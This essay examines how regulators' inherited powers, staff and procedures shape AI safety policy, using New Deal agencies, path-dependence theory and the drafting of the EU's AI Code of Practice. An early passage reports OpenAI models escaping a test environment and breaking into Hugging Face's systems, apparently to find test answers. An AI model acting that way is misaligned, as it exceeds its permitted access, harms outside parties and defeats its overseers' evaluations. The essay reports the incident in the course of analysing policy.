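# How the institutional structure of national regulators shapes which AI safety policies they adopt

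## Regulators, frontier AI and the safety measures at issue

Governments oversee the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through public bodies, whose legal powers, staff and existing procedures vary from country to country. The AI models differ much less between countries. Firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026) and offer them across the world.

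Yet the rules those firms face vary widely. The European Union adopted a binding statute, the AI Act, in 2024. The US federal government has relied almost entirely on voluntary pledges and executive orders, according to eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026), while several American states have passed their own laws. The United Kingdom has a respected testing institute but no statute on frontier AI safety. According to Chee's *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (2026), China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, applies several regulations covering lawful data, the labelling of AI content and the protection of minors, while Singapore prefers voluntary frameworks.

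The aftermath of a July 2026 incident shows the contrast. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. As Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* recounts, the models found an unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to look up the answers to the test. Over the following months, the European Commission demanded information from OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. The White House signed an accord with the heads of the large AI companies that carries no penalties. A British parliamentary committee listed the powers that the country would need and did not have.

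According to the institutional explanation, a government tends to adopt the safety measures that its existing public bodies have the legal powers, staff and procedures to carry out. On this view, governments with different public bodies will adopt different policies even if they fear the same risks. The committee's remark about where the companies are based suggests one rival explanation, which is that a country may decide against safety measures because the firms are beyond its reach, however well equipped its regulators are.

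### The terms

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined the term more narrowly as a highly capable model, adaptable to many tasks, that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The word "could" matters because a regulator has to decide whom to watch before anyone knows what a new model can do. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a legal text, and legislators have since turned to measurable criteria. US state bills generally identify developers by the amount or cost of the computation they use in training, or by their revenue, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research centre CSIS. The EU sets a lower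 threshold and can also directly designate models below it.

A regulator is a public body with legal power to make or enforce binding rules on companies. An evaluation institute tests AI models but usually cannot compel or punish anyone. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is an evaluation institute, and the Commons committee states that it "is not a regulator". The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is another, and tests models under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. An institute may know more about a model than any regulator does and still be unable to stop the developer from releasing it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, argues that AISI's own testing software gives only partial protection without the authority to act on what it finds.

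A body's mandate is the set of tasks and powers the law gives it. Its tools are the procedures it can already use, such as filing systems, inspections, export licences and fines. A ministry may have a broad mandate to promote safe AI but no procedure for inspecting a laboratory. A trade agency may have a powerful licensing procedure even though none of its tasks mention AI safety.

State capacity, which is broader than either, is a government's ability to carry out its decisions through its officials, information, money and authority. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores some of these elements separately: whether a policy names a responsible body, whether that body has legal authority, whether its funding and expertise match its mandate, and whether agencies coordinate. Separate scores make sense because a state can be strong in one element and weak in another.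 For example, the latest British budget committed a further £500 million to a package that includes frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This funding does not give officials the right to see a model that its developer prefers to withhold.

The European Commission's AI Office is not a national regulator, but it belongs in this comparison because it does the same job for general-purpose models. It is the body that OpenAI and Anthropic answer to in Europe. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office shares enforcement of other parts of the AI Act with the member states. For example, it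 and national authorities together enforce the ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, which began to apply on 2 December (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*).

### The measures

Seven measures recur in laws, bills and proposals.

- A published safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out the severe harms its models might cause and what it will do to prevent them.
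- Registration obliges a developer to enter itself or its models on a list that a public body keeps.
- Incident reporting obliges a developer to notify a public body when something has gone seriously wrong with a model.
- Government testing lets public officials examine a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards; before release, it goes by the name of pre-deployment evaluation.
- An outside audit brings in an independent party to check a developer's safety claims or its compliance with the rules.
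- Licensing forbids an activity, such as releasing a frontier model, until a public body has approved it.
- An order to restrict or withdraw a model compels a developer to limit its use or take it off the market.

Governments disagree about some of these measures far more than about others. CSIS compared nine texts: six US state bills, the safety chapter of the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, the commitments that AI companies signed at Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine ask developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and reduce them. Many also require incident reporting. New York sets a flat 72-hour deadline, while the deadlines in California and the EU code depend on severity. Illinois requires outside audits, whereas New York and California included a similar requirement in drafts but later removed it. A California bill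 that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all omit this requirement.

The four points of agreement all concern work that the developer does, and a state needs little capacity to receive a document. The comparison is still too limited to show that governments converge wherever capacity hardly matters. CSIS attributes the loss of the audit duty in New York to fierce opposition, a political explanation that leaves open whether the state could have supervised auditors. The sample also leaves out China and includes two texts that no public authority wrote.

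### Three claims about structure

The claim that institutions shape AI policy may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The claim that institutional structure shapes policy may mean that structure limits what is possible. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically feasible, and whether they are institutionally feasible, meaning that the executive branch has the capacity to develop them and put them into effect. Licensing does poorly on the institutional test because it would need a dedicated agency, along with eligibility criteria or standards for testing models before they reach the market. Stanford HAI's brief on the same work, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, estimates that all this would take months, if not years. The obstacle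 is as much time as possibility, since a parliament can create the agency it lacks. The Commons committee proposes something similar, a new regulator separate from AISI with power to pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment, according to the summary in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Technical feasibility needs separate treatment. If nobody knows how to test a model reliably for some danger, no regulator can do it, and a difficulty that all countries share does not explain why they chose different policies.

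Structure may also influence which options officials consider in the first place. An authority that has spent years policing online content will probably treat a chatbot as content too, and eNCA reports that China controls AI-generated material much as it does other online information. This match is only weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be drafts or accounts from officials showing that alternatives never came up, or that no one argued for them. In at least one American case, an alternative did come up. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then spoke of a process that would allow future models to be released only once they had been "proven safe". The order that followed in June was voluntary, but the White House did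 not choose that approach because it had failed to think of a compulsory one.

The most modest claim is that institutional structure determines the form of a measure that a government chose for other reasons. The same episode fits this claim fairly well. Mythos prompted the government to act, and it used arrangements that federal bodies could already operate: voluntary access before release, further testing agreements with CAISI and, on 12 June, an export-control directive that barred non-US citizens from two Anthropic models. On this reading, fear, elections or lobbying may explain why a government acts, while institutions explain why the measure resembles trade policy in one country and content regulation in another.

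The difference matters to anyone advising a regulator. If the limit is real, the regulator needs new powers or staff before the measure can work. If officials have never considered an option, a well-drafted proposal may be enough. If only the form is at issue, the adviser needs to find a procedure the regulator already uses that would serve the same end.

### Routes to adoption

Some measures come from legislatures, such as the AI Act and the American state laws that Tam reviews in *United States*. These state laws include California's duties to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, New York's act, and Illinois's requirement for annual independent audits.

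A regulator can also use powers it already has. In August 2026 the EU added ChatGPT to the list of digital services that face closer scrutiny under its rules for online content, without needing a new AI statute. This route is quick, but its strength depends on the existing law. For a year the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute. EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency can displace state law in this way.

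Finally, governments can ask developers to cooperate voluntarily. Under the American order of June 2026, developers may choose to give the government early access to their strongest models for up to 30 days, according to eNCA. On 1 December Downing Street announced that the prime minister had asked AI companies to be transparent and was offering them independent evaluation by AISI. Such agreements need no legal power and can begin at once. According to the Commons committee, however, they do not settle access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or what action to take when public and company assessments differ.

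Inherited structure should matter most when a regulator acts alone, since it has only the powers it was given, and least when a legislature acts, since it can create new powers. The United States may soon provide a test. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking a federal bill to expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. If such a law passes while the federal agencies stay as they are, the election will explain its adoption better than agency structure does, though the agencies might still affect how the law works.

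### Rules on paper and rules enforced

The factors that explain whether a safety measure is adopted may not explain whether it is enforced. New York's act takes effect only in January 2027 and the Illinois audits begin in 2028, so a table of laws passed would include measures from both states that no company has yet had to obey.

In Europe the gap is narrower and harder to measure. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and added that the EU could withdraw models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for a recall to be mentioned publicly in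 connection with actual incidents. By mid-October, the Commission had established no breach and imposed no sanction, according to Hardwareluxx. Lawyers also disputed whether the Act covers an incident during testing, because it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official said it could apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Office had just sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which of them were in Europe. Three months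 is a short time in which to judge an enforcer, and Virkkunen described information requests as the normal first step, with investigations possible later. But given these gaps in what the regulator knows, the reporting duty is so far only partly effective in practice.

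## How inherited institutions limit policy: historical institutionalism

The AI Office depends largely on companies to report their own incidents. American officials were in a similar position in 1933, when they set out to regulate industry while knowing little about it beyond what firms told them. The attempt collapsed within two years, while a parallel programme for farming survived. *State Capacity and Economic Intervention in the Early New Deal* (Skocpol and Finegold, 1982) attributes the difference to what each programme had inherited from earlier governments. The article, which set off what the historian Ellis Hawley calls "heated exchanges", is an early work of historical institutionalism, the study of how institutions built in the past shape later political choices.

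### Two New Deal agencies

President Roosevelt signed both laws within five weeks. The first required the Agricultural Adjustment Administration (AAA) to raise farm prices relative to industrial prices, which it came to do mainly by paying farmers to produce less. The second required the National Recovery Administration (NRA) to settle "codes of fair competition" industry by industry, covering production practices, minimum wages, maximum hours and the right of workers to organise.

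Industrialists ended up with internal quarrels, red tape and legally protected independent unions under the NRA, while commercial farmers gained income and a lasting place in government. The usual theories of political power would have predicted more success for the NRA, since pluralists expect the best-organised interest groups to win and Marxists expect capitalists to win. Industrialists were well organised, had lobbied for much the same programme since 1931 and largely controlled how the NRA ran. Farmers' organisations disagreed with one another, and most had to be coaxed into supporting production controls.

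The National Recovery Administration inherited almost nothing, so its head, General Hugh Johnson, had to assemble a staff, which grew to over 3,000. The Department of Commerce could have offered little help, because it had grown in the 1920s largely by encouraging trade associations to cooperate, while the secretary's office had shrunk. The government had hardly more information about industry than it had during the First World War. Johnson therefore took most of his deputies from business, including some from the industries they had to negotiate with, and trade associations supplied most of the people who ran the codes. Labour had representatives on fewer than 10% of the original code authorities, and consumers had them on 2%.

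The agency produced more than 500 codes, covering about 96% of American industry, and many firms fell under several codes at once. Chain stores fought independent shops, large firms fought small ones, and nobody in the agency had the standing to settle the disputes. Even the cotton mills, whose trade association ran its own code, could not keep prices stable. By the summer of 1934, the association's leaders saw that someone had to monitor the statistics and cut production before stocks piled up. But that person might have been a government expert, which the mill owners would not accept.

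The AAA was no better organised at first. Roosevelt appointed George Peek to run it under the secretary of agriculture, Henry Wallace. Peek preferred price-fixing and exports to production controls, while Wallace believed in the controls. Wheat, cotton, and corn and hogs each had two rival sections. But the AAA was part of the Department of Agriculture, whose Bureau of Agricultural Economics had spent years compiling the crop records that officials needed to work out each farmer's normal output and the payment for reducing it. The department's Extension Service, which had served farmers since 1914, supplied staff and a ready-made local organisation. Economists who had spent their careers moving between agricultural colleges and the department had already designed production controls, and they took the key posts. Peek lost a series of disputes and left, and his successor merged the rival sections.

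The Supreme Court struck down both programmes. The farm planners had a replacement ready, which Congress passed in 1936, but Congress never restored the industrial codes.

Skocpol and Finegold conclude that the government had the capacity to intervene in farming but not in industry. They judge success by whether each agency achieved its administrative goals and became established, and they acknowledge doubts that either agency did much for national economic recovery.

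Critics can object that farming was simply easier to regulate, because farmers decide what to plant once a year while factories adjust output constantly. Skocpol and Finegold reply that industry had an offsetting advantage because a few large firms dominated many industries, whereas the AAA had to coordinate millions of family farms. Both sectors also had conflicts between buyers and sellers and between owners and workers.

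The reply suggests the two tasks were comparable but does not prove they were equally hard. Alexander and Libecap (2000), in *The Effect of Cost Heterogeneity in the Success and Failure*, point instead to differences in producers' costs. A common price can rescue a high-cost firm and hold back a lower-cost rival, so producers with very different costs have trouble agreeing on one. The AAA could also pay farmers to cooperate. With only two agencies to compare, nobody can separate the effect of the crop records from that of the payments.

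### From running a policy to adopting one

Congress adopted both programmes, including the one the government could not run. The New Deal comparison is therefore much stronger evidence about whether policies work and last than about which policies governments choose. Two later arguments extend the theory to adoption.

In a 1985 essay, Margaret Weir and Skocpol asked why Sweden, Britain and the United States responded so differently to the Depression. Sweden borrowed to pay for public works. Britain kept to balanced budgets and unemployment benefits. The United States was late to adopt deliberate deficits and, after the war, relied more on tax cuts than on social spending. Weir and Skocpol traced these choices to earlier policies and to the channels through which economists reached ministers. Swedish governments already ran work schemes for the unemployed and regularly appointed economists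 to official commissions. In Britain, an existing insurance scheme kept political debate focused on benefits, and the Treasury could keep John Maynard Keynes's ideas out of policy. New American agencies hired unorthodox economists freely, but a divided Congress would not give them lasting authority over spending. Institutions explain only part of the difference, because Sweden's response also depended on a bargain the Social Democrats struck with the farmers' party in 1933.

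Peter Hall, who edited a 1989 volume on the spread of Keynes's ideas, argued more generally that to be adopted, a new economic idea must look likely to solve the problem, attract political support and be administratively workable. The last condition means that officials must consider the idea feasible with their existing capacities, and that it must not conflict with their settled habits. A lack of capacity can therefore rule out an option before any vote. Officials may also misjudge what is feasible. Goldstein (1989) makes a similar point about American trade policy, where new ideas had to "fit" existing structures. Guha and colleagues apply a test of institutional feasibility to AI licensing that closely resembles Hall's condition.

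### Path dependence

A government that lacks capacity can build it, but governments often stay with what they have. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) explains why. Pierson defines path dependence as a process in which each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely, because switching to an alternative becomes harder. This definition is narrower than the one some scholars use, which requires only that earlier events affect later ones.

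He illustrates the process with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first three draws are all red, the urn holds four red balls and one black, and the chance of drawing red has risen from 50% to 80%. The hundredth draw changes the share of red balls by less than one percentage point. Almost any final mix is possible at the start, but chance in the early draws largely determines the result.

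Pierson takes four causes of this process from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied competing technologies, and follows Douglass North in applying them to institutions. An office that receives incident reports from AI developers can illustrate these causes.

- **Set-up costs.** The government pays once for secure systems, trained staff and legal forms. Handling a second kind of report then costs little, while a different scheme would mean paying again.
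- **Learning.** Officials find out which details matter, and companies find out what officials need to know.
- **Coordination.** The forms become more useful as insurers, lawyers and other regulators adopt them.
- **Expectations.** Companies that expect the scheme to last train people for it and do not prepare for a rival scheme, which helps it to last.

After some years, a better alternative, such as permanent inspectors in laboratories, has to compete with the office and everything others have built around it.

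Pierson argues that politics makes this process stronger. A badly run company loses customers to its competitors, but a regulator rarely has any. Its results are also hard to judge, because a year without a disaster may be due to good rules or to luck. Politicians who switch to a new arrangement bear the burden now, while their successors enjoy the benefits. Ronald Reagan's budget director refused to spend political capital on a pension shortfall due in 2010, which he called "some other guy's problem". Legislators also often make rules hard to repeal because they expect their opponents to win office.

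The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that path dependence matters much. If nobody could have known that another path was better, they argue, the outcome was not an avoidable mistake. If somebody did know, investors would have had reason to pay for the better path. Pierson answers that an unavoidable mistake still helps explain how a country got to where it is now, and that no investor can collect the profits from a better public institution. He concedes that governments can sometimes order everyone to change at once, but expects this to work mainly where switching is easy.

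The argument applies less to bodies created specifically for AI, which are only a few years old and have had little time to become entrenched. Any strong path dependence must come mostly from older arrangements, such as those for product safety, export control or online content.

### Critical junctures

A critical juncture is a period in which unusually many options are open and the choice made has lasting effects. The effects last because of path dependence, in which some process keeps reproducing the choice. Pierson notes that without such a process, it is unclear why the period was critical. He also warns against looking only for dramatic events, since a small decision at the right time can have large consequences.

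The Depression was a critical juncture for American farming. Libecap (1998) finds that the New Deal increased the amount and breadth of agricultural regulation. In industry, the same crisis produced an equally ambitious law whose codes were gone within two years, although the disputes they caused helped bring about the labour law of 1935. Identifying a critical juncture therefore requires seeing which arrangements survive, as well as how severe the crisis was. It is too early to do this for the AI incidents of 2026.

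### Four kinds of gradual change

Institutions also change between crises. In their 2010 book *Explaining Institutional Change*, James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen distinguish four types of such change. They expect the type to depend on whether defenders of the existing rules can block reform, and on how much discretion officials have in interpreting or enforcing those rules.

| Kind of change | What happens | Defenders' power to block | Officials' discretion |
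|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | New rules join the old ones | Strong | Low |
| Drift | The rules stay the same while changing circumstances alter their effect | Strong | High |
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Weak | Low |
| Conversion | Officials turn existing rules to a new purpose | Weak | High |

In this account, powerful defenders of existing rules prevent their repeal. If the rules are precise, reformers can only add to them. If the rules are loose, officials can fail to update them as conditions change. Where the defenders are weak, reformers can replace a precise rule outright, while a loose one is easier to reinterpret.

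American farm policy after 1933 is an example of layering. According to Sheingate's *The Rise of the Agricultural Welfare State*, it began as an emergency measure and grew over decades into a system of price supports, acreage controls and government loans. A farm lobby that had grown alongside the AAA defended the existing programmes. The Extension Service, a network for educating farmers, underwent a partial conversion when it became the local means of controlling their output. Agriculture secretaries had unusual freedom to reorganise their department, as the theory predicts. Britain's change to metric measures, which Pierson mentions as a modest reversal of path dependence, was displacement wherever the new units replaced the old.

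The US federal minimum wage is a familiar case of drift. It reached $7.25 an hour in 2009, and Congress left it there for well over a decade while prices rose. It fits Mahoney and Thelen's definition of drift better than their conditions for it, because a fixed sum leaves officials little discretion, so the table is best read as a set of tendencies.

### Applications to AI

Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, explicitly applies historical institutionalism to AI. She discusses how to design new public bodies, including their purpose, the countries they cover, and the staff and infrastructure they need. She argues that early decisions will constrain or speed up later policy, because institutions are hard to change once they exist. She also notes that governments facing unexpected change often draw on existing institutions and legal texts, since this can be quicker than creating something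 new. Elsewhere she suggests that a new specialised body may be quicker and cheaper than reforming an old one. Both can be true if governments rely on existing institutions in an emergency and build new ones afterwards, but Stix offers design advice and does not test whether governments do this.

Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, examines how AI changes state institutions rather than how institutions shape AI policy. Drawing on theories of how war built European states, and on Bob Jessop's term "strategic selectivity", Wang argues that rivalry over AI drives governments to expand their capacity. Wang chose the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore because all four had expanded capacity, so the comparison cannot show what happens where elites feel no rivalry. This capacity is also mainly for developing AI, and a state may invest heavily in that without hiring any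 inspectors.

Neither work tests whether a regulator's inherited staff, data and procedures predict the safety measures it adopts, so the two provide little basis for conclusions about AI regulators.

### Predictions that could prove false

An explanation based on fit can easily become circular. In *The Death of State Autonomy Theory*, Domhoff complains that Skocpol's later work on social policy infers who fitted the political system from who won. Similarly, an analyst could see a regulator license AI models and conclude that it must have had the capacity to do so. To avoid this, the analyst has to record the regulator's powers, staff, information and procedures before it acts.

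The first prediction is that a regulator's first AI safety measure will reuse a procedure it already runs. For legal powers, this is nearly true by definition, because a regulator can use only the powers it has. The prediction is more informative when a regulator chooses among several lawful procedures, or when a legislature that could create a new body gives the work to an existing one. It would be wrong if, for instance, a regulator that had only ever handled paperwork began by sending inspectors into laboratories.

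The NRA's history suggests that a body without its own experts and data will hand demanding work back to the companies. Evidence of this in AI regulation would include who writes the tests, who runs them and where the staff come from. The claim would be weakened if a new institution ran its own tests within a year or two and overruled a developer based on the results.

Legislatures may still pass measures that nobody can carry out. The theory predicts that these measures will be narrowed, lapse or go unused more often than measures that only require filing documents. If authorities enforce audit and inspection requirements as promptly as filing requirements, without having hired auditors or inspectors, inherited capacity matters less than the theory implies.

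If historical institutionalism is right, governments should also respond differently to the same incident, each following the pattern of its older institutions. Near-identical measures in countries with very different regulators would suggest imitation or pressure from companies. Precise statutes with powerful defenders should expand through amendments, and their early repeal would be evidence against Mahoney and Thelen's theory.

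Domhoff's explanation competes directly with the institutional one. In his reading of early twentieth-century American social policy, reforms passed when large companies supported them or did not care, and failed when companies objected. The best tests are measures on which the two explanations disagree. If companies oppose a measure that the regulator could easily run, its adoption counts against Domhoff, while its defeat shows that regulatory capacity is not enough to get a measure adopted. If companies want a measure that the regulator cannot run, as industrialists did in 1933, Domhoff's account predicts that it will pass, and the institutional account predicts that it will not work.

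## Whom state structures favour: the strategic-relational approach

Domhoff explains policy by what large companies want, while Skocpol and Finegold explain it by what a government is able to do. The British sociologist Bob Jessop thinks the two explanations should be combined, because the organisation of a state affects whom officials hear and whose demands they can act on. He calls this the strategic-relational approach. It is strategic because people choose how to pursue their aims, and relational because whether a rule or procedure helps or hinders them depends on what those aims are.

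### Where the theory comes from

Jessop set out the approach in *State Theory* (1990), at a time when some Marxists derived the state's actions from the needs of capital and others from class struggle. His main source was the Greek theorist Nicos Poulantzas, who held that the state is a social relation. Jessop (2014) takes this to mean that the state is a set of institutions that gives material form to a shifting balance of political forces, although people often talk about it as a person ("the state wants") or as a thing that some group uses. He therefore treats state power as something to explain rather than as an explanation. To explain an EU decision, for example, a researcher would ask which officials made it, by what procedure and under pressure from whom.

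In the 1970s, the German sociologist Claus Offe argued that political institutions filter out some demands before anyone decides on them. Jessop kept this idea but made the effect depend on the strategy as well as on the group. His term "strategic selectivity" means that a state structure is more open to some actors, aims and time horizons than to others. For example, a ministry that ignores petitions may still have to answer a lawsuit, so the same group can get further by suing than by petitioning.

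### How structures and actors change each other

Jessop (2000), in *Institutional (Re)Turns and the Strategic-Relational Approach*, develops the argument by criticising the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who described structures as rules and resources that both limit people and enable them to act. Jessop objects that this treats a structure as if it were the same for everybody. If a regulator allows four weeks for comments on a long technical draft, a company with twenty lawyers can reply in full, but a charity with one policy officer cannot. Structures can also favour a time horizon. In Jessop's example from finance, British institutions encouraged short-term thinking, while the German system of banks and industry encouraged long-term thinking.

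People notice these advantages and plan around them. The charity might join forces with others, brief journalists or go to a member of parliament. It might even reconsider its aims, since Jessop holds that actors can revise, within limits, what they take their interests to be. The structure makes some strategies more likely to succeed, but it does not determine which one people choose or how well they carry it out.

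People's actions can then change the structure. If the charities win a longer deadline, they start the next consultation in a better position. Jessop calls this path-shaping and pairs it with path dependence, because inherited institutions limit people's options but people can sometimes create new ones. Nobody can change every condition at once, and some actors are much better placed than others to change anything. When strategies and structures reinforce each other for long enough, the arrangement becomes fairly stable.

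The British political scientist Colin Hay restated this as a cycle. An actor pursues a strategy in a setting that favours some strategies over others, partly changes that setting, and learns from the result. Hay gave more weight to ideas, because people respond to the setting as they understand it.

### What a count of staff and powers leaves out

Two hypothetical AI agencies each have a hundred staff, the same budget and the same power to fine. One grew out of a product-safety ministry, meets manufacturers every month and must decide within ninety days. The other grew out of a data-protection authority, holds public hearings and has a year to decide. The first will mostly hear from engineers and will probably treat safety as the absence of malfunctions. The second will also hear from rights groups and may count discrimination as a safety problem. Someone who compared only their capacity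 would have no reason to expect different measures from them.

In his lecture *The State*, Jessop distinguishes the channels that give people access to the state, the division of decisions among its levels and branches, and its means of intervening in society. Counting staff and powers mainly covers the last. In his 2016 book of the same title, he rejects the idea that the state is a neutral instrument, including in liberal democracies.

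Capacity and access also affect each other. Skocpol and Finegold attribute the National Recovery Administration's reliance on trade associations to its low capacity. On Jessop's approach, that reliance also helps to explain what the agency's codes contained. An AI regulator that cannot test models itself has a similar reason to spend more time with the companies that can.

### Drafting the EU's Code of Practice

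The EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show compliance with the AI Act, is a good case for the theory because its drafting was publicly documented. No single actor wrote the code. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began work in September 2024 and took comments from some 1,000 participants, according to Euronews (2025). The experts chaired four working groups, and the AI Office coordinated the process. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to approve the result.

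Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, describes separate workshops where the chairs met developers of general-purpose models, whom the Act calls providers. Fifteen US companies were invited, nearly half of those on the reported list. Around 350 other organisations had only the working groups and crowded plenary meetings. Participants submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. During the meeting, they could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Sources told the investigators that participants were promised minutes of the provider workshops but never received them.

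In the opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs openly list provider workshops, a survey and the working groups as ways to give feedback. The details of who could speak at the workshops and who saw the minutes come from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and from interviewees, some of them anonymous.

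The timetable also mattered. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the chronology in *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice*. Participants then had until 15 January to comment, which was less than four weeks and included Christmas. In the European Commission's second draft, the chairs acknowledged the "short timeframe" between drafts. Civil society groups often had only one or two people to follow the whole process. A dedicated workshop for them came only after the third draft, when, according to a participant from the rights organisation Article 19, officials said only minor changes were still possible.

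Industry saw the balance differently. In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, described the working groups as led by members of civil society and warned that the Code risked imposing overly prescriptive and unnecessary rules. Google had a point about headcount, but a seat in a plenary of hundreds gives much less influence than a meeting with the people drafting the Code. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain suggested that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which the Commission included civil society, which the AI Act did not require, and gave providers direct access in return.

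### What changed between the drafts

The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination as a "systemic" risk, which providers had to assess and reduce. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, for moving it to the draft's optional category of risks for further consideration, and the third draft, published on 11 March 2025, did so. The third draft also loosened the copyright rules. The second draft had asked for due diligence on third-party datasets, but the third asked for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". It also replaced a ban on uses that infringe copyright with a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

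Critics concluded that the drafting of the EU's AI code of practice favoured industry. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen of their "grave concern", as ANSA reports in *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Reporters Without Borders left the process and denounced the "exorbitant weight of industry", as De La Feld (2025) reports in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting was ending.

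The Commission had not answered Corporate Europe Observatory's questions when the investigation appeared. On its website, the Commission states that the AI Office guarantees all plenary participants access to information and a meaningful chance to contribute. The missing minutes are hard to reconcile with that guarantee, if the investigators' sources are right. The drafters' reason, as summarised by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, was that developers cannot know every use others will make of a general-purpose model, so the companies that build applications should answer for human rights violations. This argument is debatable, but it does not depend on anyone's lobbying.

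The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, still left fundamental rights off the list of risks that every provider must assess, but it now required providers to draw up their own list of other risks that might be systemic. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, said that providers had won "important concessions" and that his side had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. By the end of July, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing, and Meta had refused.

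### How well the theory fits

The AI Office's legal powers did not change between December and March, so they cannot explain why the third draft was weaker than the second. Strategic selectivity is one possible explanation. The providers had direct access and the staff to use it. They could also make the Code irrelevant by not signing it, a power the other participants would have lacked even with equal access. Meta's chief lobbyist threatened not to sign unless the text changed significantly, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. Because the Code was voluntary, the drafters had to give more weight to the objections of a few large providers than to those of hundreds of organisations that would never be asked to sign.

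Jessop's point about learning also applies here. The two-tier list gave companies a new demand that was easier to make, since they could ask the drafters to move a risk to the lower tier without arguing that it was unreal. Civil society groups disagreed about whether to stay in the process, with some fearing that staying would lend the Code legitimacy and others that leaving would weaken it. The parliamentarians bypassed the chairs and went to the commissioner. The civil society workshop slightly changed the structure itself, but it came too late to matter much.

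The evidence does not show that the provider workshops caused the changes. Google and Microsoft asked for the change on discrimination in papers to member states, whose representatives would later vote on the Code, and the investigators do not establish what anyone said in the workshops. The political mood had also shifted. At a summit in Paris in February, a month before the third draft, Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The US government's letter against the Code became public only in late April, so it does little to explain that draft, although it may have influenced the final one. A rival explanation is regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee. Unequal access could produce much the same result even with honest officials running the same meetings on the same timetable.

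For frontier safety, the case is less damaging than the critics' language suggests. The second draft had put nuclear risks and loss of human oversight in the mandatory group, and the main dispute was over whether discrimination belonged there too. A non-profit representative told the investigators that companies had resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to" their resistance on copyright. The process may have done more to narrow the meaning of safety towards catastrophic harm than to weaken the rules against such harm.

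### What would count against it

Critics object that the strategic-relational approach can fit any outcome, because its users can attribute a company's win to the structure and its loss to its opponents' better strategy. Jessop writes in *State Power* (2007) that some Marxists accuse him of giving politics priority over the capitalist economy and so exaggerating what political action can achieve. He denies that this is a fair account of his work. The Marxist objection still has some force here, because a government that wants AI investment might soften its rules even if it never met a company.

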